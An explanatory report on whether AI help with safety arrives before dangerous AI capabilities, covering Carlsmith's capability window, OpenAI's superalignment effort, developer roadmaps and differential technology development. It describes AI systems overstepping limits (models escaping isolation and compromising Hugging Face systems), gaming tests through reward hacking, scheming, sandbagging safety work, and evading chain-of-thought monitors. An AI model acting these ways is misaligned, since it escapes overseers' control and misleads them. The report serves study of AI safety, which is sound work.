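# Whether AI help with safety arrives before the AI capabilities it must check

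## The assumption that help comes first

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems behave in ways nobody intended. People used to do almost all of this work themselves. They read what a model produced, looked for failures and changed the training. AI systems now do part of the work, and leading developers plan to give them much more of it.

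Those plans all assume that AI systems will become good enough to help make AI safe before they become too dangerous to manage. An AI that checks another system has to be competent before that system can do serious damage, and developers need some reason to trust the checker. If the dangerous system came first, developers would have to inspect it by hand even though people could no longer do that well, rely on it to inspect itself, or stop building until they found another way.

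The help threshold is the capability level at which AI gives substantial help of a given kind. The danger threshold is the level at which AI could do a given harm despite existing countermeasures, which are protections that don't depend on the model's own motives, such as monitoring, secure software and limits on access. Better countermeasures raise the danger threshold. The assumption that help comes first holds for a given harm if AI reaches the help threshold before the danger threshold. The range between the two is the capability window, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot".

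### What there is to check

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are language models, which developers first train to predict enormous amounts of text and then train further to shape their behaviour. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also connect models to tools such as a code editor or web browser. The result is an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

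Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can learn reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to earn high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. A coding agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim of its own, is a harder case. Such a model may behave well whenever it expects people to be watching, so good test results would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

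Developers have several ways of looking for such problems. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does. Alignment auditing, which can draw on both, means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. One reason to give this work to AI is that it takes a lot of labour. The other is that models increasingly produce work that people can't judge well without help, such as a change to a very large codebase.

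OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a July 2026 incident in which the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. This happened during internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

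### Kinds of safety assistance

Safety assistance is work by AI systems that makes AI safer or the world harder to harm. The term covers quite different jobs:

- finding flaws, where an AI system attacks a model or criticises its output;
- auditing models, where it reads records of a model's behaviour, or examines the model's internals, for signs of unintended aims;
- safety research, where it proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results (an agent that does this for alignment with little human direction is an automated alignment researcher);
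- protecting software and public health, for instance by repairing insecure code or speeding up diagnostics, disease surveillance and vaccine development;
- forecasting risk, where it helps people estimate what the next model will be able to do and how safe it would be to build.

There is no reason to expect these kinds of help to arrive together. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important kind, and notes that each may have its own window. He suggests that helping rival parties coordinate might require less capable AI than alignment research does.

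The record so far fits that picture. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a model that wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. In the same document, OpenAI judged its models not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants. The company took four more years to reach what it calls an automated research intern.

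Part of the explanation is probably how easily someone can tell good work from bad. An attack on a model either succeeds or fails. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, and Carlsmith points out that this gives developers unusually concrete feedback for training AI to forecast. No such test exists today for a proposal to keep a much more capable future model honest. Protective work in the outside world has a different problem, because after AI has helped to design a software patch or a vaccine, somebody still has to install or manufacture it. The deployment lag is the time between a defensive tool becoming possible and its being built, trusted and used where it is needed. This lag can use up a lead that seemed long enough when judged by capability alone.

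The danger also differs from case to case. In software security, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. We could infer little from such an advantage about whether AI can audit a scheming model in time.

### From a minimal helper to superalignment

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for building a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In the software industry, the phrase means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version would be an AI system just capable enough and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align its successors.

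OpenAI's 2022 plan, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, lays out the reasoning. No known alignment method works for arbitrarily capable systems, and finding one is likely to be very difficult. People could instead build a system that does alignment research faster and better than they can. Human researchers could then move from writing papers to reviewing them, because judging research is easier than producing it. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and such a "narrower" system should be easier to align than a general one. Each generation of systems would then help people align the next.

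The plan depends heavily on the claim about judging research. If reviewers cannot tell a sound alignment proposal from a plausible but mistaken one, a large number of proposals doesn't help them much. Under the plan, reviewers would get AI assistance too, though the three authors conceded that this could amplify biases and vulnerabilities in the assistant.

The claim about narrowness matters more for timing because it is the reason to expect a low help threshold. Leike and his co-authors noted that language models fresh from initial training are not independent agents with their own goals, and that alignment research does not require unrestricted internet access. They also said the plan could fail because even the weakest model able to contribute to the research "might already be too dangerous" unless somebody had first aligned it properly. In that case, the help threshold is above the danger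 threshold, and there is no window in which models can help before they become dangerous.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AI safety podcast interview, summarised the plan as building a trustworthy researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

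The team planned to align the first automated researcher in three parts. First, it would use AI to help evaluate work that people could not judge alone, and study how models generalise from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. Second, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations. Third, it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them. This last step is a sensible precaution against scheming. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its approach assumed models could not detect and undermine supervision during training.

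According to the legal publication Lawfare, the team's job was to solve alignment before a highly dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived. The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Citing half a dozen anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined the promise precisely, so it could have meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

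The team did produce some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Its end doesn't show that automated alignment research was impossible in 2024, or that the help threshold was too high, because by these accounts OpenAI never supplied the resources for a fair attempt. The plan assumed, without stating it, that a company which expects AI to help with safety will commit resources to that help while it is also building products, and this assumption failed.

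### What developers plan now

The idea continued after the team ended. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks how alignment can keep up when frontier models already contribute to building their successors. It hopes the same models can give alignment researchers a comparable boost, and it has tested this with agents that beat a human baseline on one well-defined problem. Anthropic adds that most alignment problems are much less well defined, and that the main bottleneck could shift from having ideas to checking results. That possibility casts doubt on the 2022 claim that judging research is the easy part.

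Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as revised in October 2026, gives dates for both AI capabilities and safety work. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. By then it expects to have met most of its safety goals. These include automated investigation of attacks and AI analysis of comprehensive records of its own development work, both with a target of January 1, 2027. A broad security upgrade has a target of July 2027, some months after the capability could first arrive. Anthropic also warns that automated research could speed up AI progress more than safety measures can keep up with. GovAI, a research organisation, writes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's safety policy commits it to pursue the relevant roadmap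 goals once its systems reach the policy's threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's current target is broader than the one it set in 2023. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it has its automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and reasons that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The superalignment team was supposed to have used its automated researcher to solve the whole problem by mid-2027, months before this new target date.

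The 2022 plan also counted on a narrow system that was not an agent, whereas the system now being built is a general research agent that can work equally well on making AI more capable. Fortune (2026) describes the wider goal as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build more capable successors with little human intervention. Some people hope recursive self-improvement will yield a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear it. The original argument for a low help threshold doesn't easily apply to a general research agent.

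OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" safety progress will keep pace with capabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expects no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer with current methods of alignment and monitoring.

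Yet Pachocki also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. He considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. The assumption that help comes first has thus become a reason to keep building more powerful AI, as well as a reason to expect that doing so will be safe. He rejects using the assumption as an excuse for recklessness.

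### Existing, working and in use

The assumption that help "comes first" combines several claims. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, an early reply to that plan, distinguished some of them. It listed steps OpenAI would have to take, including building models that can help, using them primarily for alignment while slowing other research when necessary, and having some way to evaluate what the models proposed. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the others.

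Whether a defensive tool exists in time depends mostly on capability and development funding. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but it dissolved the team responsible before the team had built one.

A tool may still not work on the systems that matter, because developers often build and test methods on models smaller or older than the ones that worry them. For instance, the best method from Anthropic's automated researchers gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model. A method can also stop working as models change. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

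A safety tool also has to be in use in time. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its models but concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model is at or above a specified capability level. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

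## The capability window between useful and dangerous

The longer the capability window stays open, the more time people have to build, check and use a safety tool. Carlsmith worked out the idea in two essays from 2025. He writes mainly about the risk of AI systems taking power from humanity, but he thinks the model extends to other risks that grow with capability.

### Two feedback loops

The model starts with a single AI developer and treats AI capability as one quantity. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

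Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether the frontier of AI capabilities stays within the range developers can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track where the frontier and the limit of the range are, and capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when necessary. He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until they have melted any slime ahead (capability restraint).

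AI labour can affect both quantities. AI systems can do research that makes AI more capable, and the resulting systems do that research better still. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. In the AI safety feedback loop, people use AI they can safely control to improve the three security factors. This gives them safe access to more capable AI, which they can use to improve those factors further. He proposes "AI for AI safety", which means using the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Restraint also slows the safety loop, because a developer that holds back better models withholds them from its safety researchers too.

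If AI took over capabilities research while people still did alignment research mostly by hand, the frontier would accelerate but the safety range would not. Without a great deal of restraint, the frontier would soon pass the range. This is Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that safety work must use AI labour too.

Carlsmith calls the capability window the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this window, frontier AI can radically improve the security factors if people can get it to use its abilities that way, but it has no way to disempower humanity with a non-trivial chance of success. The AI doesn't need good motives to be in the window. It could be there because it isn't much of an agent, or because strong security contains it even though it would take over if it could.

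The zone is therefore less safe than its name suggests. Models in it are closer to being dangerous than any earlier models, and they could probably speed up capabilities research a lot if somebody used them for that.

### Ways to miss the window

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether anyone will benefit from the window. It may not exist, as OpenAI conceded in its 2022 plan.

The window may exist, but developers may pass through it too fast to get much safety work done. The likelihood of this depends on how wide the window is, how fast progress is by default, and how much developers can slow down when they try.

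The window could also be wide enough but be wasted because people cannot get the AI to do safety work as well as it is able to. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. In an evaluation failure, people can't recognise good safety research, so they can't train an AI to produce it or pick it out from the rest. In differential sabotage, a power-seeking AI deliberately does worse at safety work than at other work to keep the safety work from succeeding. Poor evaluation makes sabotage easier, but evaluation can also fail when the AI is well-meaning. In either case, a developer that went by the AI's general research ability would overestimate how much safety help it was getting.

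Other worries are more practical. The skills for capabilities research may arrive earlier than those for safety research, developers may not be able to tell when they are in the window, and they may not invest enough, as happened with OpenAI's superalignment team. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds a shortage of data and the amount of tedious groundwork. He calls these practical failures extremely serious and admits that he has no clever answer to them beyond doing the work and making time for it.

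### When safety depends on motives

Carlsmith calls the region beyond the window the "spicy zone", where AI systems are in a position to disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Option control, which limits what an AI can do, could be enough for safety inside the window, but beyond it safety also requires motivation control, which shapes what the AI wants. Carlsmith doubts that option control alone could work up to superintelligence, partly because guarding against superhuman strategies requires superhuman oversight.

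The exposure is worse if a few AIs could take over without much coordination, or if they could do it by many routes. An AI's inhibitions would have to rule out every available route. If success were likely, even a weak ambition might be enough to make an AI try.

People could go on using AI for safety work in this zone, but only if they had made enough progress on motivation control before entering it and kept making progress as the models improved. So work inside the window has to produce good reasons to trust the next models' motives, as well as better containment. One commenter on the essay wrote that nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of AI already helping with alignment are forms of option control, such as monitoring chains of thought and screening out requests meant to get around a model's safeguards. If that is right, most of the help so far is of a kind that will matter less once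 the window closes.

### How long the window must last

A simple inequality makes the timing problem easier to see. It is this report's own illustration, and Carlsmith gives no such formula. People can finish a piece of safety work in time if

(danger threshold − help threshold) ÷ capability growth per year ≥ deployment lag + time for the safety work.

The length of the window in years is the gap between the help threshold and the danger threshold, divided by the yearly growth in capability. Suppose the help threshold is 100 on some scale of capability, the danger threshold is 130, and capability grows by 10 points a year. The window then lasts three years. If the safety work takes two years and the deployment lag is half a year, people have half a year to spare. The numbers are invented, and only the way they change matters.

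| Case | Window (years) | Time needed (years) | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Capability growth doubles | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Growth doubles, and safety work goes twice as fast | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Growth quadruples, and safety work goes four times as fast | 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Growth doubles, and countermeasures raise the danger threshold to 150 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
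| Growth halves | 6.0 | 2.5 | +3.5 |

In the third case, AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, but the margin still disappears because faster research does little to shorten the half-year deployment lag. If both kinds of research speed up by a factor of k, the condition becomes 3/k ≥ 0.5 + 2/k, which holds only while k is 2 or less. With a lag of a quarter of a year, it would hold for k up to 4. Shortening the lag therefore matters more as research speeds up.

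Countermeasures widen the window by raising the danger threshold. Carlsmith's examples include AI labour that proves large amounts of code secure, and AI that monitors for rogue AI activity. The time countermeasures add depends on how fast capability grows. Raising the threshold by 20 points adds two years to the window if capability grows by 10 points a year, but only one year if it grows by 20. Countermeasures also take time to deploy.

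Slower development lengthens the window directly and gives countermeasures time to take effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI may have to pace AI development so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, 2026).

The inequality is too optimistic in assuming steady growth. If AI speeds up AI research while the window is open, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner than a constant rate would suggest.

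### Whether something else has to come first

In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that plans of this kind contain an "ordering error", because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They say that plans to align AI step by step, with AI help, never include the work needed to solve alignment, and at some point assume that the problem has been solved without explaining how.

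Whether people can use an AI safely and whether they can use it effectively are separate questions, and the first has a better answer than the second. People can use an AI without having fully aligned it if countermeasures leave it no way to take over. They still have to do the work of alignment, but they can do it in stages. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how this might go. Many copies of one AI agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on alignment techniques for its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. At each step, people have to trust only the current agent, and only to prepare the next one.

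Somebody still has to align the first agent well enough. Anthropic researchers who favour an approach called "Bumpers" think existing techniques may be adequate for early AI systems of roughly human-level generality, without a deep breakthrough. They concede that this approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. They also warn that a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes the same tests will start to select for models that pass the tests without being aligned. Others have become more hopeful about current methods. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

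Countermeasures can keep an AI from escaping, but they do little to ensure that it helps "effectively", because they can't make its research correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce a safety assessment that is convincing and catastrophically wrong. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The research would then contain errors that nobody detects. Under the step-by-step plan, people would deploy Agent N+1 based on a mistaken assessment and use it to work on Agent N+2. A narrower version of the ordering objection therefore still applies, because before people can rely on AI to do alignment research, they have to settle how to judge it, which the 2022 plan left open.

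The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, but two of its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability (MIRI, 2024). They want to enhance human researchers first, for instance by "uploading" them (running a faithful copy of a person's brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to these smarter people. Meanwhile, MIRI wants governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Enhancement is attractive because an enhanced person starts out with human motives, whereas developers have to instil motives in an AI. MIRI adds that regulators would struggle to decide when advanced AI had become safe enough to build, and that success at enhancing people would be easier to recognise.

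Carlsmith doubts that enhanced humans would be as safe as this suggests. The standard argument that capable agents will seek power applies to agents with human motives too. He suspects people feel comfortable with one another's motives largely because no individual is in a position to take over, and an enhanced individual might be. Enhancement would also take a long time, so the plan needs a long global halt, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve. He would consider giving up on AI labour only after a serious attempt to use it had failed.

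A commenter on MIRI's post questioned the premise that unenhanced human researchers can't solve alignment. By the commenter's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack on the problem, which is a small sample for that conclusion. MIRI is pessimistic mainly because the field has made little progress compared with what MIRI thinks the problem demands. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is less informative about whether an AI too weak to be dangerous could help with it.

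### Objections to the model

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, wants AI to take on a growing share of safety research, but he doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects no clear gap in time between expert-level AI researchers and the wide deployment of powerful AI agents, because capabilities advance unevenly and many companies and countries compete. He thinks that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, society will already depend on AI in applications with huge potential for harm. He also doesn't expect such a researcher to solve safety with a single brilliant insight, because he thinks AI safety, like computer security, will take many overlapping defences and a lot of infrastructure.

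Barak is also unsure how narrow the job is, and OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on the job being narrow. An AI scientist would browse the web, use training data from various sources and import other people's software, each of which gives an attacker a way in.

His example of slow adoption is MD5, a method of computing short digital fingerprints for files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. A lag that long would be far larger than any other term in the inequality.

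Barak concludes that developers should always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, instead of using AI for safety first and for everything else later. This conflicts only partly with the idea of a window, because Carlsmith doesn't need the window to have sharp edges and also wants as much AI help as possible at every stage. Early work can also shorten the deployment lag. For example, an AI that finds software flaws does little good unless there is already a way to send digitally signed patches to the affected machines, and people can build that channel before the AI exists. Barak's argument is a much stronger objection to racing to the window and leaving the safety work until then.

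In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak still rejects the view that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over from here. AI has arguably become too capable for humans to supervise reliably, but he considers it a very good sign that models don't yet show very significant scheming or collusion, because this lets developers use some models to monitor others. He warns that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

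John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised the model's basic quantities in comments under Carlsmith's essay. He accepted a single measure of capability as a reasonable simplification for a toy model, but he objected more to the safety range. It could mean the most capable system a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or the most capable one it could safely deploy given how well its staff actually coordinate, and the two may differ greatly. He also asked whose safety range and whose frontier the model describes, since humanity's survival depends on everyone's.

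Carlsmith replied that his previous essay had named most of these complications and that he had chosen simplicity over detail. He later wrote in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that he expects treating capability as one-dimensional to mislead people, because narrower or less agentic systems might provide many of the benefits of the dangerous ones.

Both of Wentworth's points affect the inequality. Skill at alignment research and skill at hacking need not rise together, so a developer could widen or close the window by choosing what to train first, an example of differential technology development (influencing the order in which technologies arrive). And with several developers, the least careful one may set the deadline. For example, the starting case could include a rival whose weak countermeasures put its danger threshold at 120. If the rival is level with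 the leader, the window lasts two years, but people need 2.5. If the rival is a year behind, it takes three years to become dangerous, which is long enough provided the rival adopts the safety methods that the leader's AI helped develop.

### Pausing inside the window

Carlsmith suggests that if people can manage only limited restraint, there is a case for saving it for the window. If they pause earlier, they have only weaker AI to help them, and if they pause later, they are working with systems that could already disempower them.

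The inequality gives the same result. A one-year pause at level 90 delays both thresholds by a year and doesn't change the length of the window. The same pause at level 110 adds a year to the window. When capability growth has doubled, that extends the window from 1.5 years to 2.5, exactly the time needed. This assumes that developers stop building more capable models during the pause but can keep using existing ones for safety research. If the pause also banned all use of frontier AI, most of the year would be wasted.

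An earlier pause can still be worthwhile if people use it to harden software or set up ways to distribute patches. In the same case, a year of early work that raised the danger threshold by 20 points would gain just as much.

Carlsmith sees no decisive argument for waiting to pause. He questions whether the capacity for restraint is limited, because an early pause could make later ones easier. Governments and companies would have practised coordinating, built some of the mechanisms for it and made a pause a realistic option. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. Whoever is racing may not stop in time, and the race itself builds momentum.

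Other harms complicate the timing further. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI spreads the relevant skills, perhaps faster than defences improve, and he counts this as a reason to pause earlier. AI could become useful for alignment research only after it has become dangerous in biology, and waiting for that help would then mean accepting the biological risk.

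Carlsmith also estimates how much a pause would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and if safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means some people die who could have been saved. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause could do this quite easily for the first few years, when researchers could do the easiest alignment work, but is less sure that it could over decades.

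Long pauses would also be hard to enforce. Governments can track large data centres, but improvements in algorithms are much harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on capabilities, or automated research might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years.

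Barak thinks a pause is infeasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would have developers meet safety standards before each new stage of development, with automated alignment research continuing throughout, rather than rely on one long pause to solve the problem for good.

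## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People can try to change which comes first, the help threshold or the danger threshold. This approach, called differential technology development, is older than today's AI systems, and its first examples came from nanotechnology and biology.

### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) and argued for it by pointing to the limits of bans. He thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, because there are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could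 wipe out humanity.

Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. He wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as much as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means of attack.

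Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds that when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context all shape its impact. Funders can affect all of this by turning "funding spigots on or off". *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage.

Applying the principle requires a forecast, and because forecasts change, the principle can support opposite policies. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He acknowledged its dangers but thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. Superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the 2014 book's arguments,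 instead uses the principle as a premise for slowing the development of machine superintelligence.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that what people count as protective depends on what they are worried about at the time. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI. Nielsen also points out that Bostrom's argument has a gap, because getting superintelligence early would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

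People often shorten the principle to a preference for defensive technologies over offensive ones. Nielsen found that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about which are which, and that each side tends to think its answer is obvious. A missile shield is meant to defend a country, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments power over individuals. Bostrom counted surveillance as risk-reducing, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen isn't sure the category is defined well enough to be useful for long-range decisions. At a minimum, he wants people with different views to keep re-evaluating whether a line of work belongs in it.

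He also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop everyone. Opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, although nobody outlawed them.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into something that research funders and regulators could use. Their model is low-emission energy. Governments can limit climate change by restricting fossil fuels, but also by advancing technologies that do the same job with fewer emissions. Sandbrink and his colleagues propose treating other dangerous technologies the same way, by asking which related technologies would reduce the risk if they came sooner.

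In a summary, Sandbrink and colleagues describe three classes of technology that reduce risk. The right-hand column of the table applies their definitions to AI.

| Class | How it reduces risk | What it could be in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology itself | Training that makes a model less likely to deceive its users |
| Defensive technology | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Repairing insecure software before an AI can exploit it |
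| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | A narrow research tool used in place of a general agent |

Safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes depend on cooperation from different people. A safety technology protects people only if whoever builds the risky system uses it, so it doesn't help against a developer who doesn't care. Defensive technology also works against careless and hostile developers, so it can raise the danger threshold for everyone. A substitute has to be good enough that people choose it.

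Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is plausible for climate change, where the harm builds up over decades and a late substitute still prevents some of it. It is less plausible when the harm is a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, because a defence that arrives afterwards does very little good.

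According to the paper, the approach works in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change the timing of its arrival. The paper finds that both are "sometimes viable", and it offers the approach as one consideration among several in governing new technology.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a much wider audience with his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) reported that the 10,000-word essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

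Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly on decentralisation. In a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency publication Unchained, Buterin complains that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Bostrom's 2002 paper contains plans of roughly that sort. He recommends pursuing surveillance vigorously, treats military superiority for "responsible" countries as an advantage, and wants powerful states to be ready, as a last resort, to act preemptively against a country that refuses to regulate a dangerous technology. For Buterin, a defence that depends on trusting whoever controls it has a serious flaw even if it arrives first.

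D/acc is also broader. The one-day summit that included Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) covered computer security, biodefence, ways for the public to work out what is true, longevity, decentralised AI and physical resilience. Nielsen's commentary on Buterin's essay highlights its remark that maximising profit will not necessarily steer technology well. The case for deliberately favouring defensive technologies depends on that being true.

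Buterin does not want to accelerate every technology. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, he wrote that he worries most about superintelligent AI, which might bring doom or irreversible human disempowerment if built the wrong way. According to Coinlive, the essay proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and adding a mechanism to industrial hardware that would allow a global "soft pause". Somebody would need the authority to trigger that pause, so restraining AI this way is in tension with decentralisation.

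The goals of getting help early and decentralising it also conflict in alignment research. The AI systems that could do the most of this research belong to a few companies, which decide how much computing power to devote to it and who may use the results, so this help can arrive early without being decentralised at all.

### Tools worth having sooner

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, want people to speed up particular uses of AI. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes their proposal as d/acc narrowed to AI and to existential risk. Some of the tools they propose, such as AI for forecasting, would help people see problems coming. Others would help rival parties agree, for instance by finding treaty terms that all of them prefer or by verifying compliance without leaking secrets.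 The rest, such as automated alignment research and pandemic monitoring, deal with specific dangers.

They don't expect to bring any of these tools forward by decades, because the market will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible. The most profitable ones may arrive only weeks or a few months earlier, while neglected ones might arrive many months or even years earlier. They argue that a small gain can still matter a great deal while AI is progressing fast, because a few months may separate models with very different capabilities. A modest speed-up could even switch the order of two capabilities, so that the one that reduces a risk comes before the one that creates it.

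Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to get such a speed-up:

- collecting specialised data, such as working notes from alignment research, and building tests that score performance on the task, since developers tend to improve whatever they can measure;
- writing scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure to follow, even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete;
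- persuading the people who control computing power to spend it on these applications early;
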